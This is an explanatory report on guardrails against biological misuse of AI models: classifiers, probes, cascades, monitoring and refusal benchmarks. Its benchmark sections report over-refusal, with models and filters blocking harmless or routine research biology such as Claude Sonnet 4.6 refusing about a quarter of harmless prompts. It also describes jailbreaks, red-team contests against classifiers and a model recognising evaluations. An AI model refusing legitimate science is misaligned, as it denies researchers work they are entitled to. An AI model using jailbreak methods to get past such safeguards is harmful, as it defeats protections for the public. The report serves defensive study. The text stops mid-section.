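# Deploying guardrails against biological misuse across AI models: the practical obstacles

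## What the guardrails are and why a pilot is not enough

Guardrails against biological misuse are technical measures that AI developers build into a model, or run alongside it, to keep people from using the model to make biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI have run them on major products since mid-2025. Guardrails are difficult to design because biology is dual-use. Much of the knowledge that helps someone develop a vaccine could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen, so a guardrail has to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones that may read almost the same.

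Two kinds of AI model pose a risk of biological misuse. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text and answer questions on nearly any subject. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as genetic sequences or protein structures, and predict or design molecules or genomes. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, mentions the view that language models mostly spread existing abilities to more people, while design tools may have more influence on how bad the worst outcome could be.

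### The layers, in the order in which they act

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, groups the available measures by function and by location in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). The functions are limiting what a model can do, shaping how it behaves, detecting misuse and intervening, controlling access, and helping others defend themselves. The locations are the model's parameters, the software around the model, and society at large.

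Data filtering comes first. Before training, the developer uses keyword lists or automated sorting to remove hazardous documents from the data, so that the model never learns their contents. But a filter broad enough to be thorough also removes useful biology, and the model may still work out missing information from harmless material. Some developers have explored removing knowledge after training instead ("unlearning"), but the Frontier Model Forum warns that users with access to the model's parameters can often restore that knowledge with modest effort.

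The next guardrail is model-level refusal. The developer trains the model on examples of declining dangerous requests and rewards it for declining. For dual-use questions, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) described a default for the general public in which the model gives high-level insight that an expert can use but withholds the step-by-step detail that a novice would need. Jailbreaks are ways of prompting a model so that it disregards its training, and they work because refusal training changes the model's behaviour but leaves its knowledge in place. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets answers to most or all of the dangerous questions in a field. When Anthropic wrote its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), universal jailbreaks against the refusals of most models were public and easy to find.

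Developers use classifiers to address that weakness. A classifier is a separate AI system, usually smaller than the main model, that reads requests and answers and flags those to be blocked. Anthropic described how it makes one in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Its staff first write down which uses they prohibit, which they might permit even though they touch on the threat, and which are plainly fine. A language model then generates examples of each, and Anthropic trains the classifier on them. An attacker now has to get past both the main model and the classifier. However, the classifier may miss a dangerous project that somebody has split into innocent-looking steps or spread over several accounts, and it can block legitimate science.

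Access control determines who may use which capabilities. It ranges from blocking users in sanctioned countries to checking identities and vetting laboratories. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biologists, has the same parameters as the company's general model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the two differ only in which requests they refuse and who may use them.

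Monitoring comes last and covers the longest period. Reviewers and automated systems look at patterns of use over days or weeks, and can find someone who is gathering information piece by piece, even if no single request reveals the purpose. Because nobody is waiting for a reply, the developer can use slower and more capable classifiers than in a live conversation. But Anthropic acknowledges that such monitoring cannot stop the exchange it detects. The developer can respond afterward by suspending the account or repairing a classifier, and in egregious cases OpenAI may contact the police.

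Developers stack these layers because each one misses some dangerous requests. If two layers each miss one dangerous request in ten, and do so independently, together they miss about one in a hundred. But if the same trick defeats both, the second layer adds no protection against it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore asks for layers whose failures are uncorrelated, which is harder to achieve than adding more layers.

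Design tools have fewer guardrails. In July 2025 the Forum found that access controls were widely used for these tools and data filtering was increasingly common, but refusal and automated detection were still only proposals. Refusal had not gone further because it is unclear what a "dangerous output" from a design tool would be.

Some controls lie outside the model. The main one is DNA-synthesis screening, in which companies that make genetic material to order compare each order with databases of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening works regardless of which AI model the customer used, if any. But when the Forum wrote, no law required it and some suppliers did not do it, so an AI developer could not count on screening to catch what its own guardrails missed.

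### Why developers act, and how deployment began

Both companies tie their guardrails to a capability threshold. OpenAI's is called "High", and in biology a model reaches it when it could meaningfully help novices who have basic relevant training create biological or chemical threats. The *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that defines OpenAI's thresholds, forbids deploying a High model until OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the risks. Anthropic has a similar threshold, which a model reaches when it could significantly help people with a basic science or engineering background obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

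The worry in both cases is uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do with their other resources. The worry is mostly about beginners. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company expected "novice uplift" soon but did not yet see models producing wholly unknown threats.

OpenAI and Anthropic both added protections without waiting for proof that they were needed. OpenAI wrote that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough, though it admitted that its assessments rest on assumptions that are hard to test. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold that would require them, but it could no longer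 rule this out. Anthropic also wanted to start improving the protections before it strictly needed them.

OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI classed as High for biological risk. OpenAI's reasoning resembled Anthropic's. It said in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that a series of small improvements could together cross the High threshold.

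OpenAI then extended the classification, which had begun as a precaution for a single agent, to nearly all its products. It applied the classification to the reasoning model in GPT-5, its next main release, and in August 2026 to the models it gave every ChatGPT user, including free users.

### How much help the models give

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of whether chatbots help novices do laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory and five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the newest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have the internet alone.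 Nobody taught the participants the methods, and the people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, which is not a significant difference. Weaker evidence favors the language-model group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the language-model group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

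The trial is fairly good evidence against an enormous effect from the models of that summer, but poor evidence that they had no effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models ran without safety classifiers, so classifiers cannot explain the result. Some of the problems were mundane: 40% of the participants with language models never uploaded an image for the model to look at, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The tasks also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues caution against reading their figures as an estimate of worst-case risk from frontier models.

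Those models are now several generations old, and OpenAI's reports on its 2026 models are less reassuring. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% on a test of hazardous biological knowledge when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, which it does to estimate ability that safety training may hide. OpenAI treats 80% as a sign of High capability, and the model passed the corresponding threshold on three of four tests, as Infobae reported. In November 2026, OpenAI also rated its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

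These scores come from models answering questions, which does not show that a person could do the work. One of the more realistic exercises for GPT-6.2 Astra had the model carry out a laboratory workflow, but Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, points out that the laboratory was simulated and the organisms benign. The model also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, which makes any score harder to interpret. The experts who examined ChatGPT agent for OpenAI in 2025 thought it would mainly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. A beginner would still lack manual skill and judgement, and the model's errors could delay even a semi-experienced person by months.

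So neither body of evidence shows how much current models help people do lab work. Hong and colleagues observed people in a lab, but with models that developers have since replaced, while OpenAI tested current models without observing people using them in a lab. Epoch AI reached a similar view of the evidence behind Claude Opus 4, finding no strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to build biological weapons and no good grounds for ruling it out, so it judged the ASL-3 precaution largely justified. That still seems sensible, but it leaves a developer unable to say how much harm a given guardrail prevents, and therefore how much cost and annoyance it is worth.

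### What changes between a pilot and wide use

OpenAI had something like a pilot before any of its models reached the High level. It ran early versions of its guardrails on weaker models such as o3, and used the experience to improve the filters and fix problems in human review. A pilot like this is useful, but several conditions change afterwards.

The most obvious difference between a pilot and full deployment is volume. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless exchange in 200 and misses one dangerous exchange in 100 (these figures are invented but not far-fetched). In a pilot with 2,000 exchanges, it raises about ten false alarms, which one employee can read in a morning. At 100 million exchanges a day, it raises about half a million. If 100 of that day's exchanges are dangerous, the filter catches 99 of them, but it also flags about 5,000 harmless exchanges for each one it catches.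 The filter is as accurate as it was in the pilot, but people can no longer review everything it flags, and the cost of running it on every exchange now matters too.

That cost also affects the quality of the guardrail. Anthropic's most impressive evidence came from large contests in which outsiders tried to defeat early classifiers. But Anthropic cautions that the classifiers in its products are smaller than those in the contests, and that it tuned them to raise fewer false alarms. Either change may make them easier to defeat, so the contest results may not apply to them.

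A full deployment also has more varied users than a pilot, and false alarms affect some of them more than others. After Anthropic retrained a classifier to resist newly found jailbreaks, it blocked 21.5% of the harmless questions in a graduate-level biology set, up from 17.9%. A working biologist would notice that increase but someone asking for a recipe would not, so a pilot with few biologists would not show the problem.

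Attackers have more time than any tester. Anthropic assumes that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and a filter that fails only at random works fairly well against such a person. If it misses one request in 100, getting thirty forbidden answers would take around 3,000 attempts, which monitoring has a fair chance of detecting. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the misses are no longer random, and after a public launch, everyone can use a jailbreak that one person discovers. Anthropic did not promise to prevent this entirely, but it expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

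Guardrails also have to cover every product that offers a model. Each way of offering it (an app, a programming interface, another company's cloud) is a deployment configuration with its own set of guardrails, and a gap in any one of them could allow misuse. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August 2026, the July versions of the same models remained in two other products. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, examined several configurations of one model for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the full production guardrails, the model refused every request in a test about evading DNA-synthesis screening. An early variant without the classifiers rarely refused until OpenAI corrected it.

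No single developer controls the last condition. A pilot covers one company's models, and a determined user can switch to another's. The Frontier Model Forum expects that guardrails on proprietary models may become obsolete if others train equally capable models without them. Of the eight developers that Epoch AI looked at in 2025, four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing on whether they tested for biological risk. Existing guardrails also vary in strength. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%.

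## Deciding which biology to block

Before a developer can build a classifier, somebody has to write down which biology it should block. The description has to be precise enough that two people labelling the same example would agree, because the classifier learns from their labels. "Anything that helps someone make a biological weapon" is too loose, since much of undergraduate biology would help a weapon-maker a little.

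Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of why a tighter wording is hard to find. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated toxic components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. A rule against helping people grow pathogens or isolate toxins would have blocked both projects. An exception for medical research would have allowed them, but it would also have let through anyone who merely claimed to be doing medical research, as Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to do.

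A request's topic and stated purpose are therefore not enough to decide whether to block it. The definition of what to block has to depend on how specific and practical the answer would be, and on which step of the work it would help with. These are all matters of degree, so any cutoff will block some requests and allow others that are very similar.

### Turning written rules into training data

Anthropic calls its written list of blocked and allowed content a "constitution". *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) includes an example for chemical weapons. The blocked list covers activities such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and it defines the most dangerous chemicals using the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The allowed list includes school chemistry, common medicines and wastewater treatment. It also includes some plainly harmful activities,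 such as hacking and counterfeiting, because this classifier should learn to recognise chemical weapons, not wrongdoing in general.

The language model that generates the training examples has not been trained to refuse. It writes requests for every category on the two lists, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that still occur. The developer then multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak styles, so that the classifier learns to recognise the subject under different phrasings. The developer trains one classifier on requests and another on answers, with a separate pool of ordinary harmless text mixed in. When the threat changes, staff can edit the constitution and regenerate the data. But a vague category in the constitution produces thousands of vaguely labelled examples.

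The allowed list matters about as much as the blocked one. When Sharma and colleagues included examples generated from the allowed list, the classifiers' robustness improved by more than 40%. Those examples contain no attacks, but they help a classifier tell harmless chemistry from the dangerous kind. A classifier that confuses the two needs a laxer threshold to avoid blocking too many harmless requests, and that lets more attacks through.

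The researchers also found that a classifier works better when built from a model with no safety training. They suspect that safety training teaches a model other rules about what is harmful, such as that all talk of explosives is dangerous, and that these rules conflict with the finer distinctions in the constitution.

Even with a good constitution, a classifier may not be capable enough to judge some questions correctly. The chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry exam but 26% from a much harder, graduate-level set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the mistakes mainly to the classifier's limited ability. That seems right for chemistry, where a treaty supplies much of the definition of what to block. In biology, the definition itself may cause some of the mistakes.

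Other developers have adopted the method, some more carefully than others. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier with public weights whose list of harmful content runs from terrorism to eating disorders. The list's only line on biology is "Enhancing pathogens, producing toxins, or bypassing biosafety". Read literally, "producing toxins" covers the research behind captopril. The line is too short to settle hard cases like this, so their classification depends on whichever model generates the training examples.

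### BioTIER's three tiers

SecureBio, the testing organisation, has a more detailed definition. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) divided biology into three tiers, split each tier into themes, and used this taxonomy to test which questions AI models refuse. They developed it with the research institute RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and others. Several AI firms helped fund the work, but Marshall and colleagues state that no funder had a role in the taxonomy, the prompts or the analysis.

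Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote all 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval to be included. A language model then rated the approved prompts on qualities such as detail and practicality, and the specialists wrote more where coverage was thin. They varied the prompts' length, tone and directness so that a model could not score well by refusing anything that contained an alarming word.

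The tiers differ in who should get an answer:

- **Catastrophe Avoidance** (249 prompts) covers the knowledge most likely to contribute to a catastrophe, such as ways around DNA-synthesis screening. Models should refuse these prompts for everyone, and Marshall and colleagues would also have developers remove the material from training data.
- **Biomedical DURC** (149 prompts) covers "dual-use research of concern", such as general methods for engineering viruses. Models should refuse these for the public but answer them for verified researchers whose institutions oversee their work.
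- **Related Biology** (144 prompts) covers material that models should always answer. Sixty of these prompts are "close to boundary", meaning that they ask harmless questions about risky subjects, such as the history of biological weapons programmes. The remaining 84 deal with ordinary biology.

The middle tier lets a developer decide whether to help with live-vaccine research based on who is asking. With only two tiers, the developer would have to help either everyone or nobody. The middle tier is useful only if the developer has some way to find out who the user is.

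### What 52 models refused

Between April and June 2026, Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. Three smaller language models voted on whether each answer contained the substance of the requested information. Answers with warnings still counted as answers, but replies with only generic information counted as refusals.

On the 398 prompts that models should refuse for the public, scores ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only ten of the prompts were consistently refused by every model. Some of this variation reflects how much effort developers put into guardrails, but developers also seem to disagree about what to block. Anthropic's models, for example, refused conceptual questions as well as practical ones more often than other developers' models did. In one theme, which Marshall and colleagues keep anonymous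 for safety, most of the 52 models answered every prompt. That theme accounted for 42–45% of the prompts that the four most cautious models wrongly answered. Those four refused nearly everything else, so their developers' definitions of what to block probably leave the theme out, whether by oversight or on purpose.

Scores on the harmless prompts were much closer together. Most models answered more than 98% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused more of the dangerous prompts than any other model, had the lowest score, at 76.3%. (SecureBio's summary, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, rounds this to 75%.) SecureBio attributes the wrongful refusals to judgement calls at the edge of risk, and the detailed results mostly support this. Of the 33 harmless prompts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused, 23 were close to the boundary. It consistently refused 38%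 of all the boundary prompts, compared with 12% of the ordinary ones. But the ordinary prompts it refused included half of those about protein engineering, which Marshall and colleagues classify as ordinary biology.

These results also show why a high refusal rate is a poor measure of how good a definition is. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 19 models, instead uses Youden's J, which here is the share of dangerous prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. On Marshall and colleagues' figures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would score about 0.73 (0.964 minus 0.237). xAI's Grok 4.20 refused only 80.2% of the dangerous prompts but answered at least 95% of the harmless ones, so it would score at least 0.75. By this measure, Grok was slightly better at telling the two apart. But Youden's J treats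 both kinds of error as equally bad, and a developer worried about a pandemic might reasonably prefer Claude because it refused more of the dangerous prompts.

### The boundary moves after release

On 2 July 2026, Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models, using the same prompts and grading, five to seven weeks after the first run. Three of the four had changed a great deal.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, May | Dangerous prompts refused, July |
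|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

None of Gemini's refusals in May came from a filter in the programming interface, but almost all of them did in July, so Google had evidently changed the guardrails around the model. The drops for Grok and GPT-5.5 were spread across many themes, so a single edited rule would not easily explain them.

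A refusal score therefore needs a date, because a customer or regulator who relies on a test from two months earlier may be relying on a guardrail that no longer exists. If the developer loosens a filter to please its users, the boundary it enforces can also drift from its written policy, and it could detect this only by repeating a test on a fixed set of prompts.

Scores on the harmless prompts changed by at most about two points. Marshall and colleagues take Gemini's result as evidence that a developer can make a model safer without making it less useful. That is encouraging, but most models already answer nearly all of these prompts, so the test would probably miss a loss of usefulness that mainly affected working biologists.

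### Harmless prompts and real research

BioTIER measures refusals of single, direct questions. Marshall and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, longer conversations or languages other than English. They also did not judge whether answers were correct or useful, so a model that answers a dangerous question wrongly gets the same score as one that gives accurate instructions. The scores show what a developer blocks when someone asks openly, and they give an upper limit on how much information that person could get.

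A second benchmark suggests that the choice of harmless prompts matters a great deal. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and data files. They adapted 61 "Routine" tasks from published research and invented 46 "Red-Team" tasks, which look like ordinary research but contain a hazard that only careful analysis would reveal. They tested ten models in 16 combinations of model and agent software, which refused between 7% and 74% of the Routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the Red-Team tasks. Nearly all the combinations refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team tasks.

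Wintermute and colleagues think the guardrails mostly reacted to surface wording. Systems that refused more Routine tasks also refused more Red-Team tasks (correlation 0.91), as one would expect if the same vocabulary triggered both kinds of refusal. One Routine task, for example, resembles work on snake antivenom and uses the word "toxin". The comparison is somewhat unfair to the guardrails because the researchers wrote the Red-Team tasks to avoid obvious warning words, although attackers would avoid those words too.

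GPT-5.5's results on the two benchmarks differ sharply. It answered about 98% or more of BioTIER's harmless prompts, yet OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the Routine tasks. Both figures can be right because BioTIER's harmless prompts tend to be short and conceptual, like a student's questions, while the Routine tasks are pieces of real research, some of which would probably fall in BioTIER's middle tier. Wintermute and colleagues claim only that refusing the Routine tasks is stricter than the standard of the journals that published the work, not that the tasks are perfectly safe. Whether over-refusal seems rare or serious depends largely on which of these sets one calls harmless.

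### A broad or a narrow boundary

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that at first blocked almost all biology. It says the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic describes four kinds of content: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless, and clearly harmless. It blocked the first two on principle and the third as a safety margin, in case the classifier misjudged borderline content.

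There are two main arguments for starting with a broad boundary. The first is that a successful attack could kill a great many people, which is far worse than the nuisance of a blocked question. The second is that Anthropic could not yet draw a precise boundary, and waiting until it could would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology. Anthropic later narrowed the boundary by rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retraining the classifier.

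*Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) argues for a narrow boundary. The paper is about which capabilities to test for, but much of its reasoning also applies to which ones to block. It recommends concentrating on work that could start a pandemic in people, or something comparable in animals, plants or the environment, because such harm may be impossible to stop once it has begun. It argues that trying to cover every possible misuse of biology would be unmanageable and would sacrifice too much knowledge and preparedness for disease. The loss of preparedness weakens the argument that blocking too much does far less harm than blocking too little, because some of the people a broad filter blocks are working on vaccines and treatments.

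Pannu and colleagues also advise against defining the danger by a list of pathogens. Modern biotechnology can move traits between organisms, so a list misses dangerous work on organisms that nobody thought to include. It can also catch harmless work on organisms that are listed. They prefer to describe capabilities, such as making a disease spread more easily, and take their starting categories from existing US policy on dual-use research. That seems the better foundation, although judging what a text would enable somebody to do is harder for annotators than checking whether an organism is on a list. BioTIER combines the two approaches by sorting prompts mainly by capability and tagging those that involve officially regulated pathogens and toxins, so that a developer can apply stricter rules to them.

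How much biology to block probably depends on the product. Wintermute and colleagues argue that no single level of refusal is correct, and that a consumer assistant open to anyone should not have to meet the same standard as a platform for verified scientists. Blocking a broad range of biology is easier to defend when blocked users have an alternative, such as a less capable model or a programme for vetted researchers.

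### Who should draw it

At present, the developer usually decides which biology to block. It knows its model and can change a constitution quickly, but it also has a commercial interest in turning away few customers, and it may employ few people who know virologists' everyday work. Outside scientists know which requests are routine, and biologists have spent decades arguing about which experiments are too dangerous to do or publish, but they also have an interest in keeping their field open. Governments have intelligence about who is trying to build weapons, and they maintain lists of regulated pathogens and policies on risky research. However, those policies were mostly written for laboratories, and a government rule would be slow to change when a new model arrives.

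Scientists and governments could reasonably define the small core of biology that every model should refuse to help with, while developers decide how much more to block in each product. BioTIER's top tier is one attempt at such a core, but it reflects the judgement of a fairly small group, and Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that its risk thresholds are partly subjective.

Whoever writes the definition can test it by having several experts label the same prompts separately and comparing their labels before they talk. If the experts often disagree, the wording is not yet good enough to train a classifier on. The overall rate of agreement can be misleading because most prompts are easy. Suppose two experts label 1,000 prompts, each marks 100 for blocking, and they agree on 900. Then both marked the same 50 prompts, and each marked another 50 that the other would allow. They agree on only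 a third of the 150 prompts that at least one of them would block.

BioTIER's consensus rule does not provide this test. Reviewers eventually accepted every prompt in the set, but Marshall and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers disagreed. Any prompts that failed to win consensus are absent from the benchmark, and those might have been the most useful for finding weak spots in the definition.

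Experts may disagree over a fact, such as whether a certain detail would really help a novice, and better evidence or a more exact rule can settle that. They may also agree on the facts but differ over how much risk is worth accepting for the sake of research, which neither more careful wording nor more training data will resolve. Someone with the authority to decide has to make that choice and write it into the constitution, or the classifier will learn an inconsistent mixture of the annotators' opinions.

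## Building a filter cheap enough for every conversation

Once a developer has decided which biology to block, it needs a classifier to apply that decision. The classifier has to check every conversation, because nobody knows in advance which ones are dangerous. The simplest design would run a second model, as capable as the first, on every conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) points out that this could double the cost of the service. A smaller classifier costs less but makes more mistakes. The engineering problem is to use a large classifier on the few exchanges that need it and screen the rest at very little cost.

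Anthropic has described its attempts in two papers published a year apart. The first describes a filter that worked but was expensive, and the second describes a much cheaper version.

### The first version

The first version, from early 2025, used the separate request and answer classifiers that Sharma and colleagues had trained. The answer classifier updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the model if the score passes a threshold, so users can read the reply as it appears instead of waiting for a finished answer to be checked. However, some harmful text may appear before the model stops. Sharma and colleagues found that this happened in 1.17% of about 10,000 answers to jailbreaks.

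Anthropic's prototype was hard to defeat but far too strict for a commercial product. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. No reported method got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model gave. However, the classifiers were built from the same model they guarded, and they refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

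To make the filter usable, Sharma and colleagues switched to a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, greatly expanded the list of allowed content and reset the thresholds. Later researchers compare their results with those from a version that covers only chemical weapons. This version cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5% on computer-generated jailbreaks unlike those in its training data. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. A filter built with the same methods for the full CBRN list refused about 1.74% of traffic.

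The 23.7% is an estimate based on Anthropic's list prices, not a measurement of computing use. In the 1,000 exchanges that Sharma and colleagues sampled, inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600, so roughly 97% of the text the classifiers processed was input. Any large saving would have to come from running an expensive classifier on less of that input, or from not processing it separately at all.

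Sharma and colleagues also used a rough calculation to show why a filter that sometimes fails can still be useful. Suppose a project has 50 steps, and a novice succeeds at each step 95% of the time with full answers and 50% of the time with partial ones. The most successful attacker in the contest got full answers to six of the ten questions. If that person also got partial answers to the rest, the chance of success per step would be 77% (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%). The chance of completing all 50 steps would fall from about 8% to about two in a million. The real effect would probably be much smaller, since a novice can ask again after a failed step, but the calculation shows why unreliable help reduces the chance of success most in long projects.

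### Judging the answer together with the question

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, also at Anthropic, describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). They retested the earlier design and found weaknesses that came from checking questions and answers separately. The answer classifier processed answers without the questions, and an answer that looks harmless by itself may be plainly dangerous when read with its question.

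A single "exchange classifier" replaced the separate request and answer classifiers. It reads the request, then reads the answer together with the request as the model writes. This needed no new training method, because the existing request classifier did the job well. But that classifier was larger than the answer classifier and now had to read the answers too, so the new design needed about 50% more compute than the old one.

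To find out whether the change was worth the money, Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to attack both designs. Each participant received access to a protected model and eight forbidden CBRN questions, and tried to find one attack that would get the model to answer all of them. Language models drew up a checklist from an unprotected model's answers to the same questions, then graded the protected model's answers against it. An answer counted if it earned at least half the unprotected model's score. A "high-risk vulnerability" was any attack that produced more than five answers that counted. The top reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

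Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the old design in 695,000 attempts, and two in the exchange classifier in 226,000 attempts. Four of the attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions, and the people who devised them reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours.

Even a successful jailbreak can leave the attacker with a worse model. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a graduate-level science test under each of two attacks they had found. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. They were not very reassured by this, because the large difference between the two suggests that somebody could find an attack that weakens the model less.

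### Screening cheaply first

The next step was to stop running the full classifier on everything. In a cascade, a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier, which determines whether to block them. The lightweight classifier can raise many false alarms, since each one uses only a little more computing and the user never notices.

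The lightweight first classifier cannot miss many dangerous exchanges, though, because the second classifier checks only what the first one flags. If the first catches 95% of dangerous exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches only about 90%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first classifier to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data. At that setting, it flagged about 10% of real traffic.

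Suppose the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. The first classifier uses about a third as much and runs on every exchange, which adds 0.33 units. The second runs on only a tenth of exchanges, which adds an average of 0.10. Together they average 0.43 units per exchange, compared with 1 unit if the second ran on every exchange. The first classifier accounts for 77% of the combined compute.

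That would make the cascade about 2.3 times cheaper than the expensive classifier alone. The reported reduction was larger, at 5.4 times, because Cunningham and colleagues also moved to newer models and made the surrounding software more efficient. They estimate that the updated expensive classifier alone would have cut the cost threefold. A developer that copied only the cascade would probably save about half.

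### Reading the model's own activations

Since the lightweight classifier now accounted for most of the computation, Cunningham and colleagues looked for a replacement. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. These contain much of the information the model has extracted from the text. A probe is a small formula that takes activations as input. The main model has to compute them anyway, so the probe needs no extra computation to obtain them.

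A linear probe, the simplest kind, estimates the probability that an exchange is harmful as:

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W is a list of weights (one for each activation) and b is a constant. Training sets W and b. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the results and b to get a single score. The function σ turns that score into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 50%, a score of 2 becomes about 88%, and a large negative score becomes nearly zero.

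Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3, a family of Google models with public weights, to illustrate how much computation filters need. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

A probe this simple makes jumpy predictions, and two changes to its training fixed much of the problem. The first is smoothing, which averages the scores of the last 16 tokens instead of using the score at one token. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4, so the probe still classifies the text as harmless. Sixteen tokens in a row that each score 2 would be flagged. In live use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

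The other change addresses a mismatch in training, where each example has one label for the whole exchange but the probe must score every token. Two exchanges might begin with the same innocent paragraph and only one go on to discuss weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout that paragraph, since half the examples containing it are labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each position a weight that grows exponentially with its smoothed score, so a position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can then give the innocent paragraph a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it gives the harmful part a high one. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm, which is appropriate when one alarm ends the reply.

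On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe missed roughly 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the cascade's low-compute classifier and almost as well as the high-compute one. It used activations from all the model's layers and performed worse with fewer.

The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only briefly and give no figure, but it could be a serious weakness in a biology filter, because the people who make those requests are the ones it most often inconveniences.

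### The production system

The final design uses the probe to screen everything and a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 to examine what the probe finds suspicious. The classifier does not simply overrule the probe. For each exchange that reaches it, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

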